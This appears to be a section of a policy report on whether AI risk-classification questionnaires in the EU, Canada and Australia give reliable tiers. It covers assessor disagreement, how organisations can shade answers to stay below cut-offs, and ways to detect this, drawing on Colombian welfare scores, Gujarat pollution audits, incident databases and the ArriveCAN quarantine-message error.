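*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied people classifying AI systems they knew. At a company with over 100,000 employees, 78 practitioners each used an online decision tree based on the final Act to classify a system of their own. Eleven did so while researchers watched, and 67 worked alone.

Each person classified a different system, so the study can't show whether two people would agree. It also doesn't report how many classifications were correct, but it does show where mistakes are likely. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of the 21 named the question about whether an EU product law required an outside check, which people can answer only if they know the product laws as well as the AI Act.

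Researchers watched several people misread the rules and choose the wrong class. Some answered the questions about banned practices based on how the system might be misused, when they should have considered its intended purpose. The researchers also warn that someone who knows the term "safety component" from machinery law could misapply it, because the AI Act defines it differently. Assessors who make such mistakes may feel sure of their answers, so asking how confident they are won't reliably catch the errors.

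Participants used definitions and worked examples most. Only 9% clicked to see an expert's contact details, although participants said in the survey that having an expert available was very helpful. Many assessors won't ask for help, even if a scheme relies on them to do so.

### Has anyone tested the government questionnaires?

None of these studies compared results from separate teams that completed the Canadian or Australian government questionnaire for the same system. The closest is *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), a classroom study of 38 students with some training in machine learning. Teams of three or four played the roles of scientist, product manager and user representative, and completed one of three forms for an imaginary video chatbot. Twelve students used the Canadian questionnaire.

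Several teams used the same form, but the researchers didn't compare their scores. They were studying how the exercise changed students' thinking, and half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Many who used the Canadian form said they didn't understand how it calculated the score. A student who used Microsoft's form said its vaguely defined questions "could vary a lot depending on who fills out" the assessment and when.

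The forms also drew attention to different harms. Five students named stereotyping as a top concern after using Microsoft's form, and nobody who used the other two forms did. Two governments could therefore give the same system different tiers even if each had a reliable questionnaire.

Testing the Canadian questionnaire would take fairly few resources. A second team could complete the form again for systems that departments have already assessed, using the project documents but not the original answers. If the two teams agreed on 80% of 50 systems, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The test should include systems close to a cut-off, such as the employment insurance model, because disagreement on one question could be enough to change the level. It should also compare individual answers, since two teams could disagree on ten questions and still reach the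 same level.

Comparing the two questionnaires that Canadian departments complete for each system wouldn't measure reliability, because the system changes in between. Australian agencies could collect better evidence with little extra work. One officer already rates the risks and another approves the ratings. If the second officer rated the system before seeing the first officer's answers, every assessment would provide two independent ratings to compare.

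### Law, facts and severity

Assessors can disagree about what the rules mean, about what the system does, or about how bad its effects would be. A remedy for one of these won't necessarily help with the others.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Evidence that guidance or software has reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Is software that predicts when a machine will fail a "safety component" of that machine? | Weak: a small rise in agreement on obvious cases with a decision tree |
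| Facts | Can a motion-tracking system identify the people it films? | None on agreement: practitioners felt more confident when a system's purpose was clear |
| Severity | Does software that reads patients' emotions significantly affect their rights? | None: agreement on hard cases fell with a decision tree |

Disagreements about law should be the easiest to reduce, because an authority can decide what a term means and publish examples. EU regulators have done this for medical devices, where assessors can also draw on decades of practice. The Commission's guidelines might do the same for AI, but nobody has yet compared assessors with and without them. That comparison would be simple to run before December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

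Disagreements about facts often come from missing information. appliedAI Institute for Europe couldn't classify one company's battery software because its class depended on whether customers used it for safety. Asking the company might have settled this, but a longer legal guide wouldn't have. Some facts are unsettled because the same product has several uses. Software that analyses documents may be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing. A form can reduce this problem by asking for one assessment per use.

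Severity is the hardest to agree on, because people can disagree about it even when they share the same facts and the same reading of the law. In the test by Hanif and colleagues, participants considered a system that measures a truck driver's tiredness and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some thought it violated human dignity and should be banned, while others thought it would benefit drivers and belonged in the high-risk class. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to put every system in the banned class. Teams filling in Canada's questionnaire make similar judgements when they choose between "moderate" and "high" effects. Replacing the adjectives with quantities, such as the amount of money a person could lose, would probably help, but none of these studies tested this.

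When software calculates the tier from the questionnaire answers, assessors can reach different tiers only by answering differently. A language model can also answer the questions, and the results so far are fairly good.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a language-model system on scenarios that the researchers generated. The system found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, where the Act's boundary is unclear and the choice of keywords could change the answer. Invented scenarios tend to include the facts an assessor needs, which real project files may not.

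### Agreeing on the wrong tier

Disagreement limits how accurate assessors can be, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever their tiers differ. The two officials in the example gave different tiers to 16 of the 100 systems, so together they made at least 16 errors, an average of at least eight each. Their agreement on the other 84 doesn't show that those ratings were right, since both could have made the same mistake.

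Assessors who use the same flawed source are likely to make the same mistakes. Five language models that read the same marketing page will all miss a risk that the company left out, and taking a majority vote won't correct the error. Instructions can have the same effect. Canada tells teams that don't know an answer to choose the lowest-scoring option. Two teams that know equally little about a system will then reach the same low level, so the rule increases agreement between assessors but also makes under-classification more likely.

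The answers counted as correct in these studies are correct only as readings of the law. Hanif and colleagues marked an answer right if it matched the class in the draft Act, but that class may not reflect how much harm that kind of system does. To check, someone would have to track the systems in use and count the people they hurt.

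## How answers can be shaded and which checks catch it

Assessors who disagree honestly will sometimes put a system too high and sometimes too low. But the organisation that fills in the form has a reason to prefer the lower tier, because it pays for the safeguards a higher tier requires, while most of the harm from a tier that is too low falls on other people.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. In Canada, a higher impact level can also delay launch. A Level II system needs an expert review before launch, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) suggests allowing, for example, one to three months for it. A Level I system needs no review, so a team with a launch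 date would much prefer a score of 42 points, which is Level I, to 43, which is Level II.

Organisations also have reasons to answer honestly. Canadian departments publish their answers, and a scandal over a mislabelled system could do more harm than a review. But the review is certain, while the scandal may never happen, or may come after the people who filled in the form have changed jobs.

### Ways to lower a score

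A company can shade its answers by describing the system's purpose narrowly or vaguely. In an example from Yew and colleagues, an AI product sold for education may count as high-risk in the EU, but the same product sold as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education faces fewer requirements and may reach the same pupils. A company could also have a person make the final decision and argue that the software only gives advice, although people tend to rely too much on such advice.

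Yew and colleagues call this kind of conduct "avoision", which obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Their AI examples are mostly predictions, which they support with cases from other fields. For instance, Chrysler designed a small car for the 2001 model year to count as a light truck, a category with easier environmental rules.

A team can also assess only one component of a larger process. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and to approve some applicants' eligibility automatically. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?* that the department rated the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", partly because only officers refuse applications. The system was still rated Level II overall.

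That answer is defensible if the question covers only what the software decides, but it looks less convincing if the question covers everything that happens to an applicant after the software has sorted the file. Das and colleagues also read Reddit posts by applicants, including one whose parents had been refused visas and who wanted them there for the birth of a child. The posts are about the visa process as a whole, so they can't show that the software delayed or harmed anyone. The answer is therefore disputed, but there is no evidence that it was dishonest.

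Splitting a system can also lower its score when the score is a sum of points. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies may fragment or rebrand high-risk systems to stay under a threshold, but gives no examples. Suppose a Canadian benefits system scores 60 points, which is Level II. Screening applications accounts for 20 points, calculating payments for 20, and features that both functions share, such as the use of personal information, for the other 20. If the department registers the two functions as separate systems, each scores 40 points and falls in Level I.

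A department could avoid a new assessment by adding functions gradually. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for one after "significant modifications", but a team could treat each addition as too small to qualify.

The simplest way to lower a score is to choose milder answers about severity. "Moderate" and "high" have no fixed meaning, so a reviewer will struggle to prove that the milder word is wrong. Only nine of the visa assessment's 65 risk questions asked for a long answer, so reviewers had little explanation to examine. Teams can also promise safeguards at the design stage to earn the 15% deduction.

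Finally, a team can repeat the questionnaire until the score falls. Version 0.10.0 of the Canadian form allows people to use it "as many times as you need". The software explains each score and stores the answers only on the user's computer, so the Government of Canada never sees the drafts.

A team can lower a system's tier by repeating the questionnaire, even if every answer is sincere. Suppose careful colleagues would give a system anywhere from 40 to 49 points, with each total equally likely. A single attempt puts it in Level I (42 points or fewer) 30% of the time. If five colleagues complete the form independently and the team submits the lowest total, the system lands in Level I 83% of the time.

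### Should the weights be public?

There is a good case for letting teams experiment, because a team that sees how many points an extra data source adds may build the system without it, which lowers the risk as well as the score. Public weights also let outsiders find flaws in the formula and object to them. For example, anyone can work out that a Canadian system with the most serious impact answers may stay in Level II. If the formula were secret, the public couldn't find such flaws, but officials who used it every day might still learn to exploit them.

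Colombia's experience with a scored questionnaire shows the danger of shaded answers. From 1994, its municipalities interviewed households and turned their answers about housing, schooling, income and other matters into a poverty score from 0 to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines the records of about 18 million people.

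The central government gave local officials the formula some time after July 1997. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above the cut-off of 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years. Separate household surveys, in which nobody gained from a low score, showed no such gap.

Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever lowered the scores had usually done it by changing the answers. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, of whom 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with half of respondents in a national survey.

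The release of the formula may not have been the only cause. Around the same time, people were learning that they needed a low score, not just an interview, to qualify. The drop was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that some politicians were using eligibility to win votes. Outside Colombia, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found households clustering at a welfare-score cut-off in Georgia.

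Civil servants assessing software have less to gain than a mayor seeking votes, and they are more exposed because their answers are published. Still, a scheme can keep its weights public and make gaming harder by recording every completed run of the questionnaire. A reviewer could then see that a team's score had fallen from 46 to 42 in an afternoon and ask what had changed in the system. Some teams would experiment less if they knew someone might look, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

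### Telling shading from ignorance and optimism

A low answer may reflect a lack of expertise rather than an intent to deceive. Early Canadian assessments often came from IT departments, according to the World Privacy Forum. Benoit Deshaies, a Treasury Board official who helps oversee the questionnaire, told the organisation that technical staff with no background in law or social effects may be ill-equipped to complete it. Departments can get help from the Treasury Board team but don't have to.

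Sometimes the rules are unclear. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that a company uses for on-the-job training. It is uncertain whether such a company counts as one of the "educational or vocational training" institutions that the EU's AI Act covers. A company that chooses the lower risk class may be reading the law in good faith.

The pattern of errors can help distinguish ignorance, optimism and deliberate shading. Ignorance should produce errors in both directions, except where a rule such as Canada's tells people to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know. Optimism should lower scores everywhere, including for systems far from any cut-off. Deliberate shading should be most common where a point or two would change the tier. To prove intent in a particular case, an investigator would need more direct evidence, such as a message asking staff to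 get the score under 25%.

There seems to be no documented case of a team deliberately gaming a government's AI questionnaire. Yew and colleagues also found little documented avoidance of the EU's AI Act, which they attributed to the law being new. The lack of cases is weak evidence that assessors are honest, because hardly anyone has looked. The closest case is that of the New York employers who paid for bias audits and then declined to post them. It shows that some organisations will withhold a bad result, but not that they will write a false answer.

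### How to look for it

The most informative check is to have someone else score a random sample of assessed systems from the project documents, without seeing the original answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat already tells departments to be ready to provide evidence for their answers "upon request", so the documents should exist. If one system in ten is in too low a tier, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such system, and the second scorer could catch it if the documents are good enough to show the error.

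The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose the second score differs from the first for 20 systems. If honest mistakes were equally likely in either direction, the first score would be too low for 17 or more of the 20 in only about one in 800 samples. Such a result would show that first scores tend to be too low, though the cause could still be optimism rather than deliberate shading.

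An evaluator can also compare the answers a team gives at the design stage with its final ones. A lower final score may mean the team removed a risky feature, in which case the system's documents should show the change. A move from "high" to "moderate" on economic harm is more suspicious if the system hasn't changed. Canadian departments have to publish only the second assessment. Publishing the first as well would take almost no extra work, and filing it on the day the team completes it would prevent anyone from altering it later.

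The third check uses only the published scores. If teams are shading answers to keep systems under a cut-off, unusually many scores should fall just below it and unusually few just above. The counts below are invented for a government with several hundred assessments. They use Canada's current scoring, in which Level II starts at 43 points.

| Raw impact score | Level | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 34–36 | I | 24 |
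| 37–39 | I | 23 |
| 40–42 | I | 36 |
| 43–45 | II | 8 |
| 46–48 | II | 19 |
| 49–51 | II | 18 |

Away from the cut-off, the number of systems falls slowly as scores rise, so we would expect about 22 systems just below it, at 40–42 points, and about 20 just above it, at 43–45. The actual counts are 36 and 8. If the 44 systems had landed on either side by chance, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. The surplus below the cut-off is about as large as the shortage above it, which is consistent with teams having moved about a dozen systems from above to below.

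The test doesn't show how teams lowered their scores. A team that drops a data source to get from 44 points to 40 has made its system safer, but it adds to the pile just as a team that reworded an answer does. Some totals may also be more common than others because many questions carry the same number of points. To rule out these explanations, an evaluator needs independent scores for the same systems, just as Camacho and Conover needed household surveys. If the pile disappears when someone else scores the systems, the original answers were too low.

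Canada has too few assessments for this test. Its departments had published 22 by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum, and almost half came from the immigration department. If four of those systems scored close to a cut-off, all four would fall below it by chance one time in 16. The employment insurance model, which missed Level II by two or three points, proves nothing by itself. A country with hundreds of assessments could run the test if it used percentages to compare scores across versions of the form. It should also check whether mitigation scores cluster just above the threshold that earns the deduction.

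### Canadian peer review starts one level too late

Canada requires an expert review of every system at Level II or above, which could catch many low answers. The reviewer's first task is to compare the answers with the documents and confirm the level. If the answers and documents don't match, the review should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. The final report must include a statement validating the level, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch.

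Peer reviewers never see systems scored as Level I, so they can catch a Level III system wrongly scored as Level II, but not a Level II system wrongly scored as Level I. A team can therefore avoid peer review by giving the understated answers that the review is meant to catch.

Suppose that teams put 60 of 100 systems in Level I, and that 12 of those belong in Level II. Of the other 40, four belong in a higher level. If reviewers checked only those 40 and made no errors, they would find four of the 16 mistakes. The published reviews would also make the scheme look better than it is, because they would confirm 90% of the levels checked, when only 84% of all the levels are right.

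The obvious fix is to review a random sample of Level I systems. A full review would defeat much of the purpose of a light tier, but reviewers could do only the first step. The Government of Canada's checklist for reviewers has three questions for that step: whether the answers are accurate, whether the documents support them, and whether any discrepancy points to a different level.

Even from Level II up, the value of the review depends on who the reviewer is and what they look at. The department that wants to launch the system chooses the reviewer, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant work experience, unless the department accepts a combination of education and experience, and they must disclose any ties to the department. Payment for the review counts as a possible conflict. The Secretariat's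 guide also recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. But the department itself vets the reviewer and decides whether a conflict is serious.

In the visa case, the National Research Council, a federal research body, did the review. According to Das and colleagues, the review dealt mainly with modelling. The Council praised the choice of a decision tree, which is easy to explain, discussed how to handle the small number of refusals in the data, and endorsed retraining the model every three months. These comments are useful, but a reviewer could make all of them without asking whether "little to no impact" was the right answer.

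### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

The best evidence on how to make such checks honest comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

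The old system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for filing false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, when a proper one for a typical plant in the study would have cost around $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

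The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed audit, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
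- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more. Fees ranged from about $700 to $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants that had kept the old system. The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. The dust figures are for fine particles from boiler chimneys.

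| | Old system | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but in the repeat readings 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, while the repeat readings did not. If the clustering had come from plants cleaning up only as much as the law requires, it would have appeared in both sets of readings.

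The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so better auditors choosing to join the scheme can't explain the drop.

Duflo and colleagues also measured emissions at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits, which is about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

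The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the pollution cuts came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator could disconnect a plant's electricity, but it mostly reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise it separately. Two years is also too short to tell whether plants, auditors and the colleges would eventually learn to collude. The reform made reports more honest but didn't improve coverage, as around 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit in a given year. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits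 of about $7,300.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over most directly, because a Canadian department chooses its own reviewer much as a plant in Gujarat's old system chose its auditor. That system shows that qualifications and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to keep reviewers accurate. Canada's reviewers work under better conditions in some ways, since departments publish the reviewers' findings and many reviewers come from universities or public bodies that don't depend on repeat business. Nobody has measured whether these conditions keep them accurate. A central office could remove most of the doubt by assigning reviewers from a pool and paying them itself.

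The repeat readings are harder to copy for AI questionnaires. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but no instrument measures the severity of a wrongful visa refusal. Two honest reviewers may disagree about it, as the low agreement in the EU classification tests suggests. Paying reviewers to match a second opinion on severity would give them a reason to guess what the second reviewer would write.

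Second checks should therefore focus on facts, such as which data a system uses, whether it connects to other systems, how many people it affects, and whether officers open the file before they sign. To check severity ratings, a central office could compare reviewers across many systems and look for those who are consistently lenient.

A risk tier based on honest answers also needs to carry consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their emissions because the regulator was prepared to punish them. If the only added requirement of a higher tier is to publish another document, more accurate answers may not reduce the harm.

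A government with enough AI systems could test whether it matters who chooses and pays the reviewer. In 2025, for instance, US agencies listed 110 AI uses that they had first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. A central office could let the agencies choose the reviewers for half of these uses, assign and pay the reviewers for the other half itself, and then have a separate team re-check all 110 decisions. If the error rates resembled Gujarat's, the team would find about 16 wrong decisions in the first half and three in the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

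## Whether higher tiers have seen more harm

Honest answers and independent reviewers can ensure that a system's tier matches what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Finding out whether systems in higher tiers hurt more people requires recording each system's tier before launch and then counting the harm.

An evaluator would record every system's tier, score and form version on the day it goes into use, because people who know that a system failed will tend to rate it as dangerous. The evaluator would then follow all the systems for the same period, say two years, including any that the government withdraws. They would search equally hard for harm in every tier, and the people judging the harm wouldn't know the tiers.

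The evaluator would also need to know how many people each system affected. Suppose one system wrongly refuses 50 of the 10,000 people it handles, and another wrongly refuses 500 of a million. The first has ten times the rate of wrongful refusals, but the second harms ten times as many people. A tier might track the rate of harm but not the total, or the reverse, so a fair comparison reports both.

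### How many systems the test needs

Suppose that 1% of lower-tier systems and 4% of higher-tier systems cause serious harm within two years. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tiers are really the same. The standard formula gives the number of systems needed in each tier:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.01)² ≈ 420

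The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, and the middle bracket reflects how much the two rates vary by chance. With 420 systems in each tier, the evaluator would expect about four harmful systems in the lower tier and 17 in the higher one. Because that is only about 21 systems in total, a few hidden failures could change the result. If people reported only half the harms in each tier, the observed rates would be 0.5% and 2%, and the evaluator would need about 860 systems per tier.

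Canada has 409 registered systems but had published only 22 assessments by August 2024, far too few to compare harm rates between tiers. Even if none of those 22 systems had caused serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. A bigger difference between tiers would be easier to detect. For example, detecting the difference between the 15% and 2.5% rates in the invented example of 1,000 systems would take about 76 systems per tier.

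Counting harmed people instead of harmful systems doesn't solve the problem, because a single fault can hurt thousands of people and still be evidence about only one system.

The comparison can be wrong, however large the sample, if harm is detected more often in one tier than another. If 4% of systems in each tier caused harm, but staff found every case in the higher tier and only a quarter of those in the lower tier, the evaluator would see rates of 4% and 1%. Canada's 2023 rules could have this effect because they required no notice to clients at Level I, so people harmed by a Level I system were less likely to know that software was involved.

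A more practical test would measure errors continuously instead of waiting for disasters. An independent team could re-check a random sample of each system's decisions and work out how much money the errors cost people. If the average cost differed between tiers by as much as it typically varies within a tier, about 16 systems per tier would be enough to detect the difference. Spot checks on Canada's employment insurance model already supply this kind of data. Such checks would miss rare catastrophes, but they would show whether systems in higher tiers make costlier mistakes.

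### When safeguards hide a correct ranking

As in the invented example of 1,000 systems, working safeguards can make a good scheme look useless. Scores can help an evaluator judge the scheme despite this effect. The figures below, also invented, use Canada's current scores and assume that Level II safeguards prevent three-quarters of serious harm and that each band holds the same number of systems.

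| Raw impact score | Level | Harm rate without Level II safeguards | Harm rate the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–21 | I | 1% | 1% |
| 22–42 | I | 3% | 3% |
| 43–63 | II | 6% | 1.5% |
| 64–84 | II | 10% | 2.5% |

The average harm rate is 2% in both Level I and Level II. Without the safeguards, it would be 8% in Level II and still 2% in Level I.

The scores contain more information than the levels. All systems within a level have the same required safeguards, yet harm still rises with the score, so the score does rank risk. Harm then falls at the cut-off of 43. If the trends in the table continue up to the cut-off, about 4% of systems just below it cause harm, compared with 1% of those just above. These systems should be nearly alike apart from their safeguards, so the drop suggests that the safeguards prevent three-quarters of the harm. The evaluator can then divide the 2% seen in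 Level II by a quarter to recover the original 8%.

This comparison fails if teams adjust their answers to stay under the cut-off. The group just below the cut-off would then include systems that belong above it, and if those are unusually dangerous, the safeguards will look better than they are. The comparison also assumes that safeguards work as well at 80 points as at 43. Comparing rates of 4% and 1% again takes about 420 systems on each side, all scoring close to the cut-off. Evaluators in most countries would do better to compare the cost of errors there too.

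### What researchers have matched so far

No published study appears to have assigned AI systems to tiers before use and then compared the harm caused by systems in each tier. Most of the schemes are new, and the EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet. Researchers have instead worked backwards from harm, using incident databases compiled mostly from news reports.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to attach tiers to incidents. It used language models to group news reports into 54,386 incidents and gave each incident one of four risk levels from the EU's AI Act. In testing, the model that assigned the levels matched the experts' choice only 54% of the time. It did much better on simpler questions, such as whether the harm arose before or after deployment (94%).

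Better labels would not make this a test of the tiers. The model chose each level after reading about the harm, so a shocking outcome could raise the rating. The database also leaves out systems that caused no reported harm, so nobody can calculate a harm rate from it. The same incidents could therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how many systems are in each tier. Suppose that 60 of 100 recorded incidents involve high-tier systems, each incident from a different system. If 200 of a country's 1,000 systems are in the high tier, the harm rate is 30% in that tier and 5% elsewhere. If 700 are, the rate is 9% in the high tier and 13% elsewhere.

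Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rising number of incidents is also hard to interpret, because people may be using AI more, journalists may be reporting more of the harm, or each use may have become more dangerous. News-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harm. They are more likely to include a chatbot that helps a teenager plan a suicide than a benefits system that underpays thousands of people by $20 a week.

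The number of entries can also differ greatly from the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the increase probably comes from three entries that each describe many users, such as a statement by OpenAI about its users.

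Severity ratings are also unreliable. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database, one of the main collections, often rate the same incident differently. An evaluator who used those ratings would have unreliable data on outcomes as well as unreliable tiers.

Designers who build tiers from these databases risk copying the databases' biases. *CORTEX* (2025), a framework for scoring AI systems, is based on the most frequently cited incident types. Harms that journalists overlook will have little influence on scores built this way, and the scores would look better than they are if tested against the same database.

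The databases are still useful for finding kinds of harm that a questionnaire leaves out. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) similarly argues that they are reasonable material for testing ways of mapping risk, despite the reporting bias.

### What developers expected and what happened

Two studies compare recorded incidents with what organisations wrote about their risks. They are relevant to whether people can assess their own systems, although neither uses tiers.

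*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 461,000 model cards, the descriptions developers post with AI models on the Hugging Face website. Only 9,668, or 2%, contained any substantive information about risks. The researchers compared the 37,401 risks mentioned in those cards with 869 incidents.

| Kind of risk | Share of developers' stated risks | Share of recorded incidents |
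|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

About half of the incidents involve developers' two main worries, so their concerns aren't misplaced. But developers rarely mention malicious use, such as scams with fake videos. The gap between their concerns and the incidents may be exaggerated, since fake videos of politicians attract news coverage, and the models in the incidents are mostly not the ones whose cards the researchers read. The gap still suggests a weakness in questionnaires about a system's normal operation, because a team can answer every question accurately without considering how a criminal would use the system.

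The second study is closer to a real test because it uses warnings that companies issued before the harm. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that could matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies that provided or used the systems. In 45% of cases, a company had already disclosed that type of risk, while in 50%, no company disclosed it either before the incident or in its next filing.

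Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 62% of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, the rate for harms to society was 29%, so chance doesn't explain the 1%. Organisations that only used a system had disclosed the risk type in advance for 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for those that supplied one. This difference matters for governments because they often buy their systems.

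Companies write filings for investors, so they may leave out harms that cost the company nothing. A questionnaire with direct questions about effects on the public could pick up more of these harms. But the pattern fits the worry that organisations classifying their own systems mainly notice harms that will cost them money.

The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This may not reflect better risk assessment, because a company that lists every possible risk will have disclosed the type of every incident. A questionnaire that put every system in the top tier would likewise identify every harmful one.

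### Who has to report an AI incident

Mandatory reporting could replace newspapers as the source of data, but the current duties are too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the rules as of May 2026 and found reporting duties specific to AI only in the EU, California and New York. The EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. California requires reports from a handful of frontier developers, and New York will do so from 2027.

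The two state laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires the reports to be public. A benefits office that wrongly cut off 5,000 people would not have to report it under either law. The EU's rules cover more everyday uses, but the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the legal definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Few reports about high-risk systems are likely before December 2027, when the delayed rules for those systems start to apply.

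The EU's data will also be a poor basis for comparing tiers. The EU requires reports of harm only for high-risk systems, apart from a separate duty for general-purpose models. Even if low-risk systems caused as much harm, the official record would show nearly all of it in the high-risk tier. To compare tiers, a government would need to apply the same reporting duty to all of them, with each report stating the system's tier and the number of people it affected. A short form would be enough for the lower tiers.

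Companies are unlikely to supply the missing incident data voluntarily. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, companies reported 33, or 1.7%, in their filings. Regulators already log recalls of AI medical devices, but there is no equivalent log for government software.

### What a single case can show

Without such data, people argue from well-known failures. These cases can show how an assessment went wrong, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim such as "an officer always catches the error". But they can't show how often systems in a tier cause harm, because people choose these cases for the harm involved.

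Suppose a government has ten Level II systems and one of them causes a scandal. The chance of at least one such failure is 18% if the true harm rate is 2%, and 57% if it is 8%. The scandal is therefore some evidence for the higher rate, but it is easily compatible with the lower one. It also gives no information about Level I, where a similar failure might never have reached the news.

### ArriveCAN's wrong quarantine orders

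Canada launched the ArriveCAN app in April 2020 to collect health information from travellers and later made it mandatory. In October 2021 the Public Health Agency of Canada published an algorithmic impact assessment for it, according to the Open Government Portal. The assessment put the system in Level II.

The Government of Canada describes the assessed function as the automated scanning of travellers' proof of vaccination. The agency reasoned that the app's effects could "be considered reversible". If the software failed to recognise a document, a border officer would inspect it by hand and decide what the traveller had to do.

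On 28 June 2022, the Canada Border Services Agency released a version of the app with a fault on Apple devices. When travellers saved a half-finished form and came back to it later, the app could leave their quarantine status at the default, "not exempt", instead of calculating whether they were exempt. About 10,200 fully vaccinated travellers who had no duty to quarantine then received messages telling them to do so and warning of fines of up to $5,000.

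The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) explains why the border officers didn't stop the messages. Officers used a separate program to determine each traveller's status. It correctly showed these travellers as exempt, so the officers let them through. The program didn't display ArriveCAN's wrong answer and corrected it only if an officer changed something in the file, which the officers saw no need to do. The app then automatically sent the quarantine orders and passed the wrong status to public health staff, who could phone people to check that they were complying.

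The border agency identified the fault on 14 July and fixed it on 20 July, but travellers did not get a correction until 26 July. The error affected 0.5% of the forms submitted during the period, so the agency argued that routine monitoring would probably have missed it. But the agency had known of the danger since at least April, when its contact page already offered a form for vaccinated people who received quarantine messages by mistake. The Commissioner found that the agency had broken the law by not taking all reasonable steps to keep the information accurate.

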